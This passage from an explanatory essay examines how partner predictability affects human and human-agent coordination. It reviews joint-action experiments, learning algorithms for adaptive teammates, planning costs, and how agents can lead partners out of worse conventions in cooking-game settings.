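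In a more careful version of this check in the 2013 experiment, Vesper and colleagues shuffled the order of one partner's trials and recalculated the gaps between movements that had not taken place together. The gaps grew in both conditions, but significantly more for visible partners. So the good coordination of hidden partners depended less on what the other person did on a given trial and more on both people doing roughly the same thing every time.

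The calculation also suggests why steadiness didn't help people who merely sat side by side in the 2011 study. Two people can each be regular and still respond at different speeds. If nothing leads them to aim for the same moment, the difference between their average response times may matter more than the variation around each average. Steady timing helps once both partners are trying to respond at the same moment.

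### Signaling to a partner who can see

In the 2016 experiment, people who could see each other took more curved paths to the planet. The area between their path and the direct line was about 125 square centimeters, compared with 115 when the partner was hidden, a standardized difference of 0.96. A curved path is less efficient, but Vesper and colleagues interpret the extra curve as a signal that helped the partner judge when the cursor would arrive. Pairs arrived closer together when their paths curved more and when the curvature varied less from trial to trial. The pairs that did best had both, so the signal worked better when people gave it consistently.

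The signaling pairs therefore had more variable timing than the hidden pairs but coordinated about as well. In the terms used here, their action entropy was higher, but each person could observe enough of the other's movement to keep the conditional entropy down. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured standard deviations, and converting these into bits requires knowing more about how the times were distributed.

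Both partners in the space game had the same information. They always got the same target in the same place with the same obstacles, so they lost nothing by doing the same thing every time. Vesper and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sacheli and co-workers (2013) that is more like the kitchen with two pots. Two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either at its narrow top or at its wide base, and only the leader knew which. The leaders exaggerated the height, speed and grip size of their movements, which helped the followers tell where to grasp.

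A leader who always reached for the top would have been perfectly predictable but wrong whenever the instructions called for the base. The leaders kept the variation that the task required and made it easier to read. In *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* (2020), Sabu, Curioni and colleagues discuss the same experiment and add that leaders made their movements less variable. These findings are compatible because a leader can reach for the top in the same exaggerated way every time the top is the right place to grasp.

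### A partner who pulls on an elastic band

In most of this research, the participants choose how steady to be. Sabu and colleagues controlled the partner's variability instead. Each participant sat across a table from a confederate, who played the partner as the experimenters instructed, and an elastic band connected their hands. A barrier kept them from seeing each other's movements. Eight targets lit up in turn on each side of the table, for one second each. Both people had to hit the center of their own targets and land at the same moment.

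The band pulled harder when the two targets were farther apart. In the high-variability group, the distance between the targets changed a lot over the sequence, so the participant felt a wide range of forces. In the low-variability group, the distance stayed nearly constant. The average distance was about the same in both groups, and in the first experiment the participants' own targets were identical across groups.

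A partner who pulls in many different ways might help a person learn by forcing them to try more ways of moving, but the person may only be able to use that experience if they can tell which pull is coming. The possible benefit is suggested by a finding from Wu and co-workers, which Sabu and colleagues cite, that people whose own movements varied more in task-relevant ways early in training learned faster, perhaps because they explored more.

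The three experiments differed in how much the participant could predict. In the first, the confederate followed a new sequence on each of ten repetitions, so neither the force nor its direction was predictable. In the second, the confederate repeated a single sequence five times, so both were predictable. In the third, the force followed the same pattern on all five repetitions, but its direction kept changing.

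| What the participant could predict | People analyzed | Average miss with high / low variability | Average gap between landings with high / low variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither force nor direction | 36 | 1.03 cm / 0.86 cm | 100 ms / 92 ms |
| Force and direction | 40 | 0.85 cm / 0.88 cm | 107 ms / 101 ms |
| Force only | 39 | 0.88 cm / 0.84 cm | 102 ms / 97 ms |

When the pulls were unpredictable, people with the highly variable partner missed their targets by about 20 percent more. The partner's variability accounted for about 15 percent of the differences in accuracy between participants. When the pulls were predictable, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A Bayesian test found the data about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is moderate evidence for no difference. The ratio was again close to three in the third experiment.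 People apparently coped with large variation in the partner's force if they knew how strong each pull would be, even when they didn't know its direction.

The accuracy results are consistent with the idea that unpredictability harms coordination but variation alone does not. The timing results are less favorable to this idea. In the second experiment, participants knew everything they needed to know about the partner's sequence, but those with the highly variable partner were still less well synchronized. The difference was only 6 milliseconds, but it was consistent enough that the type of partner accounted for about a quarter of the differences between participants. Synchronization was also worse with the variable partner in the other two experiments, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the first, and the data from the third were nearly uninformative either way.

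Sabu and colleagues suggest that predictability helps people with joint timing only when the partner's movements also vary very little. A simpler explanation may be that varied pulls are physically harder to handle. The formula for $V$ covers only which action the agent chooses, but a person also has to carry the action out, and a strong pull can be hard to handle even when the person expects it. The confederate's targets also differed between the groups, so the confederate's own movements may explain part of the gap.

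Participants may also have accepted worse timing in exchange for better aim. In the first two experiments, their aim improved over the repetitions while the gap between landings grew. In the first experiment, the gap grew from 89 milliseconds on the first repetition to 103 on the tenth. A pair that earned a single score for aim and timing together would have had to decide how much worse their timing could get for a more accurate hit. Without such a score, we can't tell whether the variable but predictable partner was better or worse overall.

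Sabu and colleagues conclude that a variable but predictable partner made people more flexible. They base this on how accuracy changed with the strength of the pull in the high-variability groups. With the unpredictable partner, people missed by more when the pull was stronger (a correlation of 0.29 on the first repetition and 0.13 on the last). With the fully predictable partner, they missed by slightly less when the pull was stronger (−0.15 and −0.14). With the partly predictable partner, a weak positive correlation on the first repetition was no longer detectable by the last.

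This is thin evidence that variability builds flexibility. The correlations are small, and with the fully predictable partner the reversal was already present on the first repetition. (The confidence interval printed for that correlation contains only positive numbers, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.) The researchers acknowledge that they did not test participants afterward with new forces, so nobody knows whether any flexibility would carry over to another partner. The high-variability group also didn't significantly outperform the low-variability group on accuracy or timing in any of the three experiments. The safest reading is that predictability stopped variation from reducing accuracy but may not have made it an advantage.

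The comparison between predictable and unpredictable partners also relies on separate experiments, with different participants, different numbers of repetitions and somewhat different ranges of force. It is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between high and low variability, which Sabu and colleagues made within each experiment.

### Taking turns in a written conversation

Conversation partners usually have to predict what the other will say and when they will finish, because the typical gap between turns in speech is only about 200 milliseconds, less time than people need to plan a reply from scratch. Lelonkiewicz and Gambi (2020), in *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions*, asked whether partners also make themselves easier to predict. Eighteen pairs typed definitions of common words in a chat window, alternating one word at a time, and 26 people wrote definitions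 alone, also one word at a time.

Pauses between words varied less when people worked in pairs than when they worked alone, after adjusting for average pause length and the length of the definition. But the time people spent typing each word varied more in pairs, mainly when the word being defined was ambiguous, such as "bat". The pairs' definitions were also harder to predict. Another 55 people tried to guess the last word of each definition and which word it defined, and they did worse at both when a pair had written it.

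Lelonkiewicz and Gambi point out that the joint task was harder than writing alone, which confounds the comparison. People writing together don't know what their partner has in mind and may have to change plans after every word. One person may be defining the animal and the other the piece of sports equipment. Definitions of ambiguous words were less predictable even when people wrote alone, so difficulty by itself makes content harder to predict. The experiment therefore can't show whether partners try to make their content predictable and fail, or don't try.

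The pauses were steadier whether or not the word was ambiguous, so difficulty is a less likely explanation. Still, people in pairs may fall into a shared rhythm without trying to help each other. They can also think while their partner types, which could even out their own pauses.

Pairs whose pauses varied more wrote better definitions. Lelonkiewicz and Gambi ran this analysis at a reviewer's suggestion and say the cause is unclear. Good writers may have paused when they had something to work out and continued quickly when they didn't. If so, the variation was responsive to the task, and a pair that kept an even rhythm would have had smoother turns but a worse definition.

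### What carries over to teams of people and programs

These experiments give some reason to expect that people who want to coordinate with a program, but can see little of what it is doing, will make their own timing steadier. They also suggest that steadier timing will help a partner who can't observe much. But apart from the schematic hand, every partner was a person, and participants may behave differently if they think a program can't notice or won't reciprocate. The samples were also small, and Vesper, Sebanz and Knoblich worked on all three studies of reduced timing variability and on the one with the elastic band.

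In these experiments, the participants steadied their own movements, or the experimenters decided how variable the confederate would be. Nobody made their partner's behavior simpler, as an agent does when it blocks one way round a kitchen so that its partner always takes the other. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to being restricted in this way, or about what they stop doing as a result.

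The tasks also leave out many of the reasons a cook needs to vary what they do. In the space game, a person could do well by making the same movement in the same time on every trial, but a cook has to change what they are doing when a pot is about to burn. *Joint Action*, a review of this research, gives the example of two people carrying a sofa to another room. When they reach a closed door, the one closer to it opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight. Both have to change what they are doing, and they coordinate well because each can see why the other has changed.

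Wallot, Mitkidis and colleagues (2016) make a related criticism in *Beyond Synchrony*, that many studies linking synchronized behavior with better performance use simple interactions that need little planning. Their own experiment recorded the hand movements and heart rates of pairs building model cars, and found benefits from reduced synchrony. Two people can do different things at different times and still know exactly what to expect of each other, so less synchrony doesn't have to mean less predictability. But the result is a reason not to judge a team by how closely its members' movements match, particularly when the work goes faster if they divide it up.

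Timing also matters less in Overcooked than in these laboratory tasks. The game advances in discrete steps, so an agent gains much more from knowing which way its partner will turn than from knowing to within 10 milliseconds when the partner will press a key. A cook who moves at a perfectly even pace can still be impossible to predict at a fork, and hesitating before every turn may reveal which way a cook will go.

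The players in Overcooked can also see each other, so they are closer to the visible condition of the space game, where people relied less on steady timing. Whether seeing a partner helps a program depends on which signals it has learned to use. A person may exaggerate a movement toward the plates to signal that they are about to fetch one, but an agent trained only with other programs may never have encountered such a signal. For that agent the person's variation is unstructured, even if another human would understand it immediately. Training the agent to interpret the signal would lower the conditional entropy as effectively as making the person behave the same way every time, and the person could still respond to the state of the pots.

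## How much learning and planning does a simpler partner save?

An agent with a new partner doesn't know the odds that the formula for $V$ takes as given. It has to learn how the partner behaves, notice when that changes, and compute a good response. This takes rounds of play or computing time. A simpler partner can reduce both, but the saving may be tiny in a long partnership.

### Working out who the partner is

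Suppose a substitute cook is one of eight equally likely types, each with a fixed routine, and the pair earns 10 points per round once the agent adopts the matching routine. The agent can use a round to run a test that earns nothing but rules out half of the remaining types. Three tests narrow the eight types to four, then two, then one, so the agent goes three rounds without earning points.

| Rounds together | Agent knows the type | Agent has to find out | Share lost |
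|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 970 | 3% |

With $N$ equally likely types, the agent loses $\log_2 N$ rounds, which is also the entropy of the partner's type in bits. Cutting the list from eight types to two saves two rounds, or 20 points, however long the pair works together. That is 20 percent of the possible score over 10 rounds and 0.2 percent over 1,000.

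In a very short partnership, the agent may do better not to learn about its partner. If it can earn 4 points per round by working alone, running all three tests first earns more than working alone only if the partnership lasts more than five rounds. With two types, running the single test earns more if the partnership lasts at least two rounds.

The example slightly overstates the loss, because an agent with two types left could try the routine that suits one of them. It would earn 10 points half the time and learn the partner's type either way, which reduces the average loss from 30 points to 25. But real partners rarely reveal their type so clearly. If a yes-or-no observation is right only 80 percent of the time, it carries at most 0.28 bits, and the agent needs at least eleven of them to collect three bits. Unstructured variation therefore makes a partner's type harder to identify and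 its next move harder to predict.

### Partners who react to the past

Some partners choose their next move based on the last few moves of both players. With six actions each, there are 36 joint actions per step, so a partner who reacts to the last $m$ joint actions can face $36^m$ histories. An agent that knows nothing else about this partner has to learn a separate response for each history. The table shows how long it would take to see every history 100 times if the agent could visit them all equally often and the state of the kitchen didn't matter.

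| Joint actions the partner remembers | Possible histories | Steps needed | Overcooked games of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3,600 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 129,600 | 324 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 4,665,600 | 11,664 |

Chakraborty and Stone (2013) proved in *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate* that an agent can learn to cooperate with such a partner without knowing how much the partner remembers, as long as it knows an upper limit, $n$. Their algorithm, LCM, builds one model of the partner for each memory length up to $n$ and picks the shortest one whose predictions don't differ significantly from those of the longer ones. It usually acts on that model but sometimes explores histories it has rarely seen.

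With probability at least $1-4\delta$, LCM's average reward comes within $5\epsilon$ of the best possible after a number of steps of order

$$\frac{N_K\,n^3\,T^3}{\epsilon^7}\,\log\frac{n N_K |A|}{\delta}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $N_K$ is the number of histories that matter to the partner, $T$ is how many steps ahead the agent plans, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. If the agent allows for a partner that remembers three joint actions but the partner uses only one, the bound depends on 36 histories instead of 46,656. Each further joint action that the partner remembers multiplies the bound by at least 36, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by about 128. These are worst-case figures from a purely theoretical paper, and a practical learner might need far fewer steps.

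A partner with a long memory can still be easy to learn. Chakraborty and Stone describe a partner who plays heads whenever the other player has played heads an even number of times since the start. The partner's choice depends on the whole history, but the agent only has to track whether the count is odd or even. LCM can also handle such partners if its initial list of features includes the relevant one.

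If the list lacks that fact, LCM guarantees only roughly the security value, which is the most an agent can be sure of earning on average whatever its partner does. In the two-direction game this is 3.75 points per lap, which the agent gets by walking clockwise on three laps in eight, chosen at random. In *Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone describe another algorithm that gets close to the best response against partners with limited memory, but it must also be given an upper limit on that memory.

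A partner with a short memory also allows the agent's own policy to be simple. Zhu and Lin (2026) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that if a partner uses only the last $K$ steps, some best response also uses only the last $K$ steps and involves no randomness. They also show that if the agent doesn't know which of several such partners it faces, finding the exact best response may be impossible for any computer, even if none of the partners remembers anything. The agent can still settle for an approximate answer, as the agent with three tests did.

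### Partners who change

Even after identifying its partner, the agent has to notice when the partner's behavior changes. Suppose a cook switches direction with probability $q$ before each lap, and the agent copies the cook's direction from the previous lap. They then match with probability $1-q$. In the two-direction game, this cook spends half the laps going each way, and the agent averages $8(1-q)$ points, or 7.2 if $q$ is 0.1. Always walking clockwise averages 5 points, so copying is better only if $q$ is below 3/8.

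Frequent switching can be easy to predict. If a cook switches before every lap, an agent that copies the cook's last move never matches, but an agent that has learned the pattern can match every time. The last move doesn't help the agent predict the next one only when $q$ is 1/2.

An agent that relies on a long record adjusts more slowly. Fictitious play is a learning rule that chooses the best response to how often the partner has taken each action so far. If a cook walks counterclockwise for 100 laps and then permanently switches to clockwise, an agent using this rule keeps going counterclockwise until clockwise laps make up 3/8 of the record. The agent earns no reward for 60 laps, whereas an agent that copies the partner's last move loses the reward for only one.

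But a long record helps when the partner acts randomly with fixed probabilities. If a cook goes clockwise on nine laps in ten, with no pattern, fictitious play soon settles on clockwise and matches the cook 90 percent of the time. The copying agent matches only 82 percent of the time, because it copies each exception on the next lap, when the cook has usually gone back to clockwise.

### Partners who are learning too

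A partner may also change its behavior in response to the agent. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether any learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with such a partner. The learner, Alice, and her partner, Bob, play the same simultaneous-move game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Bob is adaptive if his choices depend on Alice's past actions, possibly all of them.

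Alice succeeds if her long-run average reward is at least what she would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start. This comparison accounts for any way Bob might have responded differently to that action. Loftin and Oliehoek call any shortfall adaptive regret.

Alice can't reliably succeed with a Bob who never forgives a mistake. Suppose one Bob cooperates for 2 points a round as long as Alice plays action 1, but switches forever to a safe action worth 1 point if she ever plays action 2. Another Bob does the same with the actions swapped. Alice can't tell which Bob she has before her first move, and that move permanently rules out cooperation with one of them. The best average she can guarantee with either Bob is 1.5 points a round, which she gets by choosing an action at random and sticking to it.

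This Bob only has to remember whether Alice has ever made the wrong move, so even a partner who follows a very simple rule can be impossible to learn about safely. Chakraborty and Stone's main analysis excludes him by assuming that the long-run reward from any policy doesn't depend on where the pair starts.

Loftin and Oliehoek then make Alice's task easier by considering only "open-ended" partners. If Alice commits to one action for good with such a partner, her long-run average reward doesn't depend on what she did before, so earlier mistakes do no permanent harm. Loftin and Oliehoek show that Alice can still fail in a game where each player picks one of $N$ actions and a round earns 1 point if the actions match and 0 otherwise.

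Suppose Alice experiments for a while and then settles on one of $N$ actions forever. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, so she learns nothing from her experiments. At least one action had at most a $1/N$ chance of being the one she settled on, and Bob makes that action his favorite. After his random phase, he plays it whenever Alice played it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Alice could have earned 1 point per round by playing Bob's favorite, but she has probably settled on another action, which earns $1/N$ on average. With ten actions, she earns on average at least about 0.8 points per round less than she could have.

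Now suppose Alice never stops experimenting. Bob knows her algorithm, so he can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and only then starts matching her. Every action would eventually earn 1 point per round if Alice stuck with it, but she nearly always switches before Bob starts matching her. With ten actions, her shortfall is about 0.9 or more.

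Alice's algorithm could also leave it to chance whether she ever settles. For each such algorithm there is a Bob who causes a shortfall of at least about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

This is 0.32 with ten actions and approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The general theorem requires at least three actions, so it doesn't cover the two-direction game.

The result is weaker evidence about human partners than it may seem, because each Bob has to be designed for the particular algorithm he defeats. He is also a strange teammate, since he plays at random for long periods when he could be matching Alice. Loftin and Oliehoek don't explicitly consider his payoffs. They point out that if Alice decides at random whether to settle, it may be impossible to program the Bob who defeats her. They leave open whether some computable learner can succeed with every computable open-ended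 partner.

But Alice fails because no fixed trial period is long enough to evaluate an action, and a partner who uses an ordinary learning rule can cause the same problem. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play and the pair has walked counterclockwise for 100 laps. If Alice switches to clockwise, she earns nothing for about 60 laps, until Bob follows, and then 10 points per lap. A 50-lap trial would wrongly suggest that clockwise is worthless. After 1,000 counterclockwise laps, she would have to wait about 600 laps for Bob to follow.

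Alice can learn again if her average reward from trying an action for a fixed number of rounds is a good estimate of what that action will earn in the long run, whatever happened before the trial. Loftin and Oliehoek call such a partner "flexible" and cite an existing algorithm that has no adaptive regret with flexible partners. Another algorithm works even if the required trial period grows during the game, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. Alice can also learn with a Bob who reacts only to her last $k$ actions, because after $k$ rounds her actions from before the trial no longer affect him.

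Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. For example, he might use the simplest of the strategies that do best given what he expects of Alice. If he were sure that she would always play action 1, he wouldn't prepare a punishment for action 2. They leave finding an algorithm that works under such assumptions to future research.

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025) let the agent watch recorded games between members of a population before joining in. They assume that each member does nearly as well as the best fixed response to whatever its partner has done, and that any two members cooperate well. An agent that hasn't seen the recordings still can't rely on cooperating with the population, because its members may use conventions that the agent can't guess.

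If the agent tries to imitate the population perfectly, the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the length of the game, because members may react to everything that has happened so far. It needs far fewer if it imitates them only until the pair reaches a good pattern and then keeps playing its part in that pattern. A partner who responds well to the agent's average behavior will either keep to the pattern or move to something better. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn how the partner would react to every possible history, even though the partner can keep adapting.

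### Planning with a random partner

An agent that knows its partner's policy exactly still has to compute a response. A planner can do this by listing what might happen over the next few steps. If the planner has six actions to choose from, it has to consider six branches per step when the partner has only one possible action in each situation, and 36 when the partner might take any of six.

| Steps ahead | Partner has one possible action | Partner has two | Partner has six |
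|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 216 | 1,728 | 46,656 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 248,832 | 60,466,176 |

Every action the partner might take adds a branch, however unlikely it is. A cook who does the expected thing 99 percent of the time adds as many branches as one who acts at random, unless the planner ignores unlikely actions. Real planners can merge branches that lead to the same situation, so the numbers in the table are upper limits.

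Carroll and colleagues built a planner for Overcooked that took the other player's policy into account. For this planner, they made their models of human play deterministic because planning with random ones would have been "too computationally expensive". Even then, planning was feasible on only two of the five layouts.

This simplified the model of the human but didn't make real humans any less varied. When Carroll and colleagues paired the planner with a simulated human that differed from its model, the two could get stuck, and the team scored much worse than it did with an accurate model. If the partner really were deterministic, the planner would save the same computation without ignoring anything the partner might do, although it would still need an accurate model of the partner's rule.

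Carroll and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require searching through branches during play. They treated the human model's moves as part of the environment and trained a policy to respond to them. The trained agent can choose its actions quickly, but the training takes computation beforehand.

### Inferring the partner during play

Some recent methods also do much of the work of identifying partners during training. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to infer a good response from recent games. They first created 36 partner programs with different hidden preferences, such as a strong preference against picking up dishes, and trained a best-responding agent for each. The transformer then learned to predict what the best-responding agent would do in a new situation, given records of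 the pair's games.

CooT starts with no record of a new partner, adds each game as it ends, and keeps the last five. Its parameters stay fixed, so it adapts only through this record. Wang and colleagues tested it with 10 or 15 unfamiliar partner programs per layout, for 50 games each. They compared its scores with those of an agent trained specifically for each partner. In the table, a score of 1 would match that agent's.

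| Layout | Imitation without any history | One policy trained with many partners | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bothway Coordination | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| All five | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

CooT scored highest in Bothway Coordination, but this is poor evidence that it can infer what a partner is like, because the players work in separate zones and imitation without any history did almost as well. The ring with several recipes is better evidence, because CooT scored far higher there than either alternative. Across all layouts, it scored 43 percent below the specially trained agents. Some of that gap may come from poor execution rather than a failure to infer what the partner is like, so making partners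 simpler wouldn't necessarily close it.

CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner. Wang and colleagues also took the policy trained with many partners and updated its parameters during play, but its overall score stayed at 0.44. This suggests that 50 games are too few for ordinary training to adapt a policy to one partner, at least with this method.

When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced one partner with another in Coordination Ring, CooT took one to six games to recover, with an average of 3.67. At that rate, if a partner changed habits every ten games, the pair would spend more than a third of its games recovering. The test covered only three pairs of partner programs, though. Keeping more than five games in the record made CooT worse. Wang and colleagues think this is because older games no longer reflected the partner's behavior, which is also a problem for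 fictitious play.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict the next state of the kitchen as well as to choose its actions. The next state depends partly on the partner, so the agent had to learn to anticipate the partner's move. Without the prediction task, the agent scored lower when its partners were unfamiliar programs. The agent trained with the task also predicted human partners' movements better than chance, although it had trained only with programs.

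Pairs tended to score higher in games where the agent predicted the human's movements more accurately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. But the score depends on both players, so the correlation could also arise because predictable humans made it easier for the agent to play well.

The agent mainly inferred how skilled its partner was. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, expecting the partner to add another. With a less trained partner, it put the onion in a different pot to make sure at least one soup got started. Inferring skill is useful, but distinguishing three skill levels provides at most 1.6 bits of information and may not reveal which way a partner will walk. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own partner programs preferred to go clockwise round the ring and others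 counterclockwise.

Each agent trained for three billion steps, or nearly 12 million games. A developer doesn't have to repeat this training for each new partner, but it helps less with partners who behave unlike any in the training population.

These methods weaken the case for a simpler partner most when the partnership is long. Someone who will play hundreds of games with an agent has little reason to give up useful habits to save the agent 15 games of learning, so a designer has little reason to reward the agent for stabilizing that person's behavior. But a substitute cook who stays for three games will leave before CooT has finished adapting, and could greatly reduce how much it has to learn by always taking the same route.

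## How do a human and an agent become locked into one convention?

A human and an agent who settle on a route early have little left to learn about each other, but they may have settled on the worse route. In the two-direction game, they can keep earning 6 points per lap when 10 are available, even if both respond perfectly to what they have seen the other do.

### From an accident to a convention

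Suppose a crate blocks the clockwise route on the first morning, so the human and the agent both walk counterclockwise and earn 6 points per lap. Someone removes the crate overnight, but each has only seen the other walk counterclockwise, so walking counterclockwise is still the best response to what they have observed. They do so again the next day, which gives each more evidence that the other will keep walking that way.

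The human's action entropy is now zero, so the agent can match every lap. The agent earns 6 points per lap, more than the 5 it would average with a human who chose directions by coin toss, so the convention looks like a success compared with a disorganized start. If the agent turns clockwise on its own, it earns nothing until the human follows.

If the human uses fictitious play, that wait grows by six laps for every ten laps the pair has walked counterclockwise.

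### When switching pays

Suppose the pair has $N$ laps left, and moving to clockwise costs $m$ laps at zero points. Staying earns $6N$ and switching earns $10(N-m)$, so switching pays only if

$$10(N-m) > 6N, \quad\text{or}\quad N > 2.5m$$

If $m$ is 10, switching earns more than staying only if more than 25 laps remain. With 20 laps left, staying earns 120 points and switching earns 100, but with 100 laps left, staying earns 600 and switching earns 900.

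The agent may also doubt that the human will follow. Suppose the human follows with probability $q$, and otherwise the pair returns to the old way after $m$ wasted laps. Switching then pays only if

$$N > m\left(1 + \frac{3}{2q}\right)$$

| Chance that the human follows | Laps needed | Laps needed if $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2.5m | More than 25 |
| 50% | More than 4m | More than 40 |
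| 25% | More than 7m | More than 70 |
| 10% | More than 16m | More than 160 |

If an agent can notice a failed attempt sooner, it is worth trying with fewer laps left. At even odds and $m = 10$, an agent that can tell after two laps that the human won't follow needs more than 28 laps left instead of 40.

A long partnership doesn't make switching worthwhile for an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so that each lap counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. In an endless partnership, switching then increases the agent's total discounted reward only if $10\gamma^m$ is greater than 6. For $m = 10$, $\gamma$ has to be above about 0.95, so an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 maximizes that total by walking counterclockwise forever.

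If the human uses fictitious play, switching becomes less attractive the longer the agent waits, because $m$ grows and $N$ shrinks. The table shows a partnership of 100 laps that begins counterclockwise.

| Laps already walked | Laps lost by switching | Points still to come if the pair stays | Points still to come if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 540 | 840 |
| 25 | 15 | 450 | 600 |
| 40 | 24 | 360 | 360 |
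| 60 | 36 | 240 | 40 |

So the agent has to switch during the first 40 percent of the partnership, however long the partnership lasts. After that, staying with the worse convention is the right decision.

Some pairs stay in a worse convention by mistake, not because they are locked in. Suppose a pair has 100 laps left and would lose 10 laps by switching, and the human is sure to follow. By staying, the pair gives up 300 points. An observer who sees only two cooks walking counterclockwise can't tell this mistake from lock-in without estimating $N$, $m$ and $q$. The pair may also be able to reduce $m$ by talking, possibly to zero if the agent can announce the change and the human believes it.

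### Leading a partner who adapts

The agent can sometimes leave a convention with less loss of joint reward than an abrupt switch would cause. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) analyzes an agent whose teammate always plays the best response to the agent's previous action. The agent knows this rule and can't communicate. The table gives the joint reward in the paper's main example.

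| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts in the top left corner and earns 25. If the agent jumps to action 2, the pair earns nothing for one round. The teammate then follows, and they earn 40 from then on. If the agent plays action 1 first, the pair earns 10. The teammate responds with action 1, the agent moves to action 2 and they earn 33, and then the teammate follows and they earn 40.

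Stone and colleagues compare routes by adding up how far each round's reward falls short of 40, including the opening round. The total is $15 + 40 = 55$ for the jump and $15 + 30 + 7 = 52$ for the detour, so the detour loses less even though it takes a round longer. They assume that the game lasts long enough for leaving to earn more than staying, which here takes three rounds after the opening one. With only two, the pair earns 50 by staying and at most 43 by leaving.

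Detours like this are fairly common. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size and counted those with at least one starting point from which the agent should not jump straight to the best action. There were 44 such games with three actions per player and 928 with ten, although the larger games also have many more starting points.

A teammate with a longer memory is more expensive to lead. Suppose the teammate best-responds to the agent's last three actions. The agent now has to play action 2 twice at zero points before the teammate follows, so the jump costs 95 and takes six further rounds to repay. The detour costs 96, because the teammate also lingers at the intermediate step, so the jump is now the cheaper route. (The paper prints 106 for the detour, but its own cost rule gives 96.)

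The route is also harder to compute when the teammate remembers more actions. Within 30 seconds on a 2009 laptop, the algorithm solved games with 60 actions per player when the teammate remembered one action, but only games with four actions per player when the teammate remembered five.

Still, the agent does better with a partner whose memory is limited than with one whose memory is unlimited. In the two-direction game, a partner who responds to the last ten laps follows the agent after four clockwise laps, because 4/10 is more than 3/8. This is true whether the pair has walked counterclockwise for 10 laps or for 1,000, so switching increases the total reward whenever more than 10 laps remain.

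Stone and colleagues also let the teammate act at random in some rounds. This can change which outcome the agent should aim for. In one of their games, the best joint action earns 100, but random moves by the teammate can reduce that to 70. Another of the agent's actions earns at most 99 but has a higher average across all of the teammate's moves. The agent should aim for the 100 when 30 percent of the teammate's moves are random, but for the 99 when 40 percent are.

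In the two-direction game, clockwise remains the better target however random the partner is, and a more random partner slightly reduces what the agent loses by leaving the old convention. If the human picks a direction by coin toss on one lap in five, the pair earns 5.4 points per lap in the settled convention, and an agent that goes clockwise alone earns 1 point per lap by luck. With $m = 10$, switching then increases the total reward if more than about 22 laps remain, instead of 25. Unstructured variation therefore weakens lock-in, although it also lowers the reward in both conventions.

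### Uncertain teammates and larger teams

With a single teammate who best-responds to its recent actions, the agent can always reach the best joint action by playing its part and waiting for the teammate to adapt. Whether such a pair stays locked in therefore depends on how much reward the agent would lose while waiting. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that with two or more such teammates, the agent cannot always reach the best joint action.

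In one example, an agent joins two teammates who each have two actions. Each teammate does best by keeping its current action as long as the other does, whatever the agent chooses. The agent can raise the team's reward from 5 to 8, but the team can earn 20 only if both teammates change, and neither will change first. A program that joins two people with a settled routine could face the same obstacle if they respond to each other in this way.

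A teammate may also be trying to lead. Agmon and Stone describe a game in which the one teammate might be a follower, a leader who thinks the agent is a follower, or a leader who thinks the agent is also a leader. If the agent guesses the type correctly, it loses 12, 6 or 0 points respectively on the way to the best outcome. If all three types are equally likely, the agent does best to assume a follower, with an expected loss of 14 points, but it loses 17 if the teammate is a leader who thinks the agent is also a leader.

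In a pair, a wrong guess about the partner only reduces the reward collected along the way. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) found that in a team of four, a wrong guess can permanently lower the team's reward. In its example, one agent leads, two teammates follow, and the fourth is of unknown type. If the agent mistakes the unknown teammate for a follower when it is a leader, the two work against each other for a round or two. By the time the agent notices, the followers have settled into a cycle that neither leader can break, and the team averages 3.5 points per round instead of 20.

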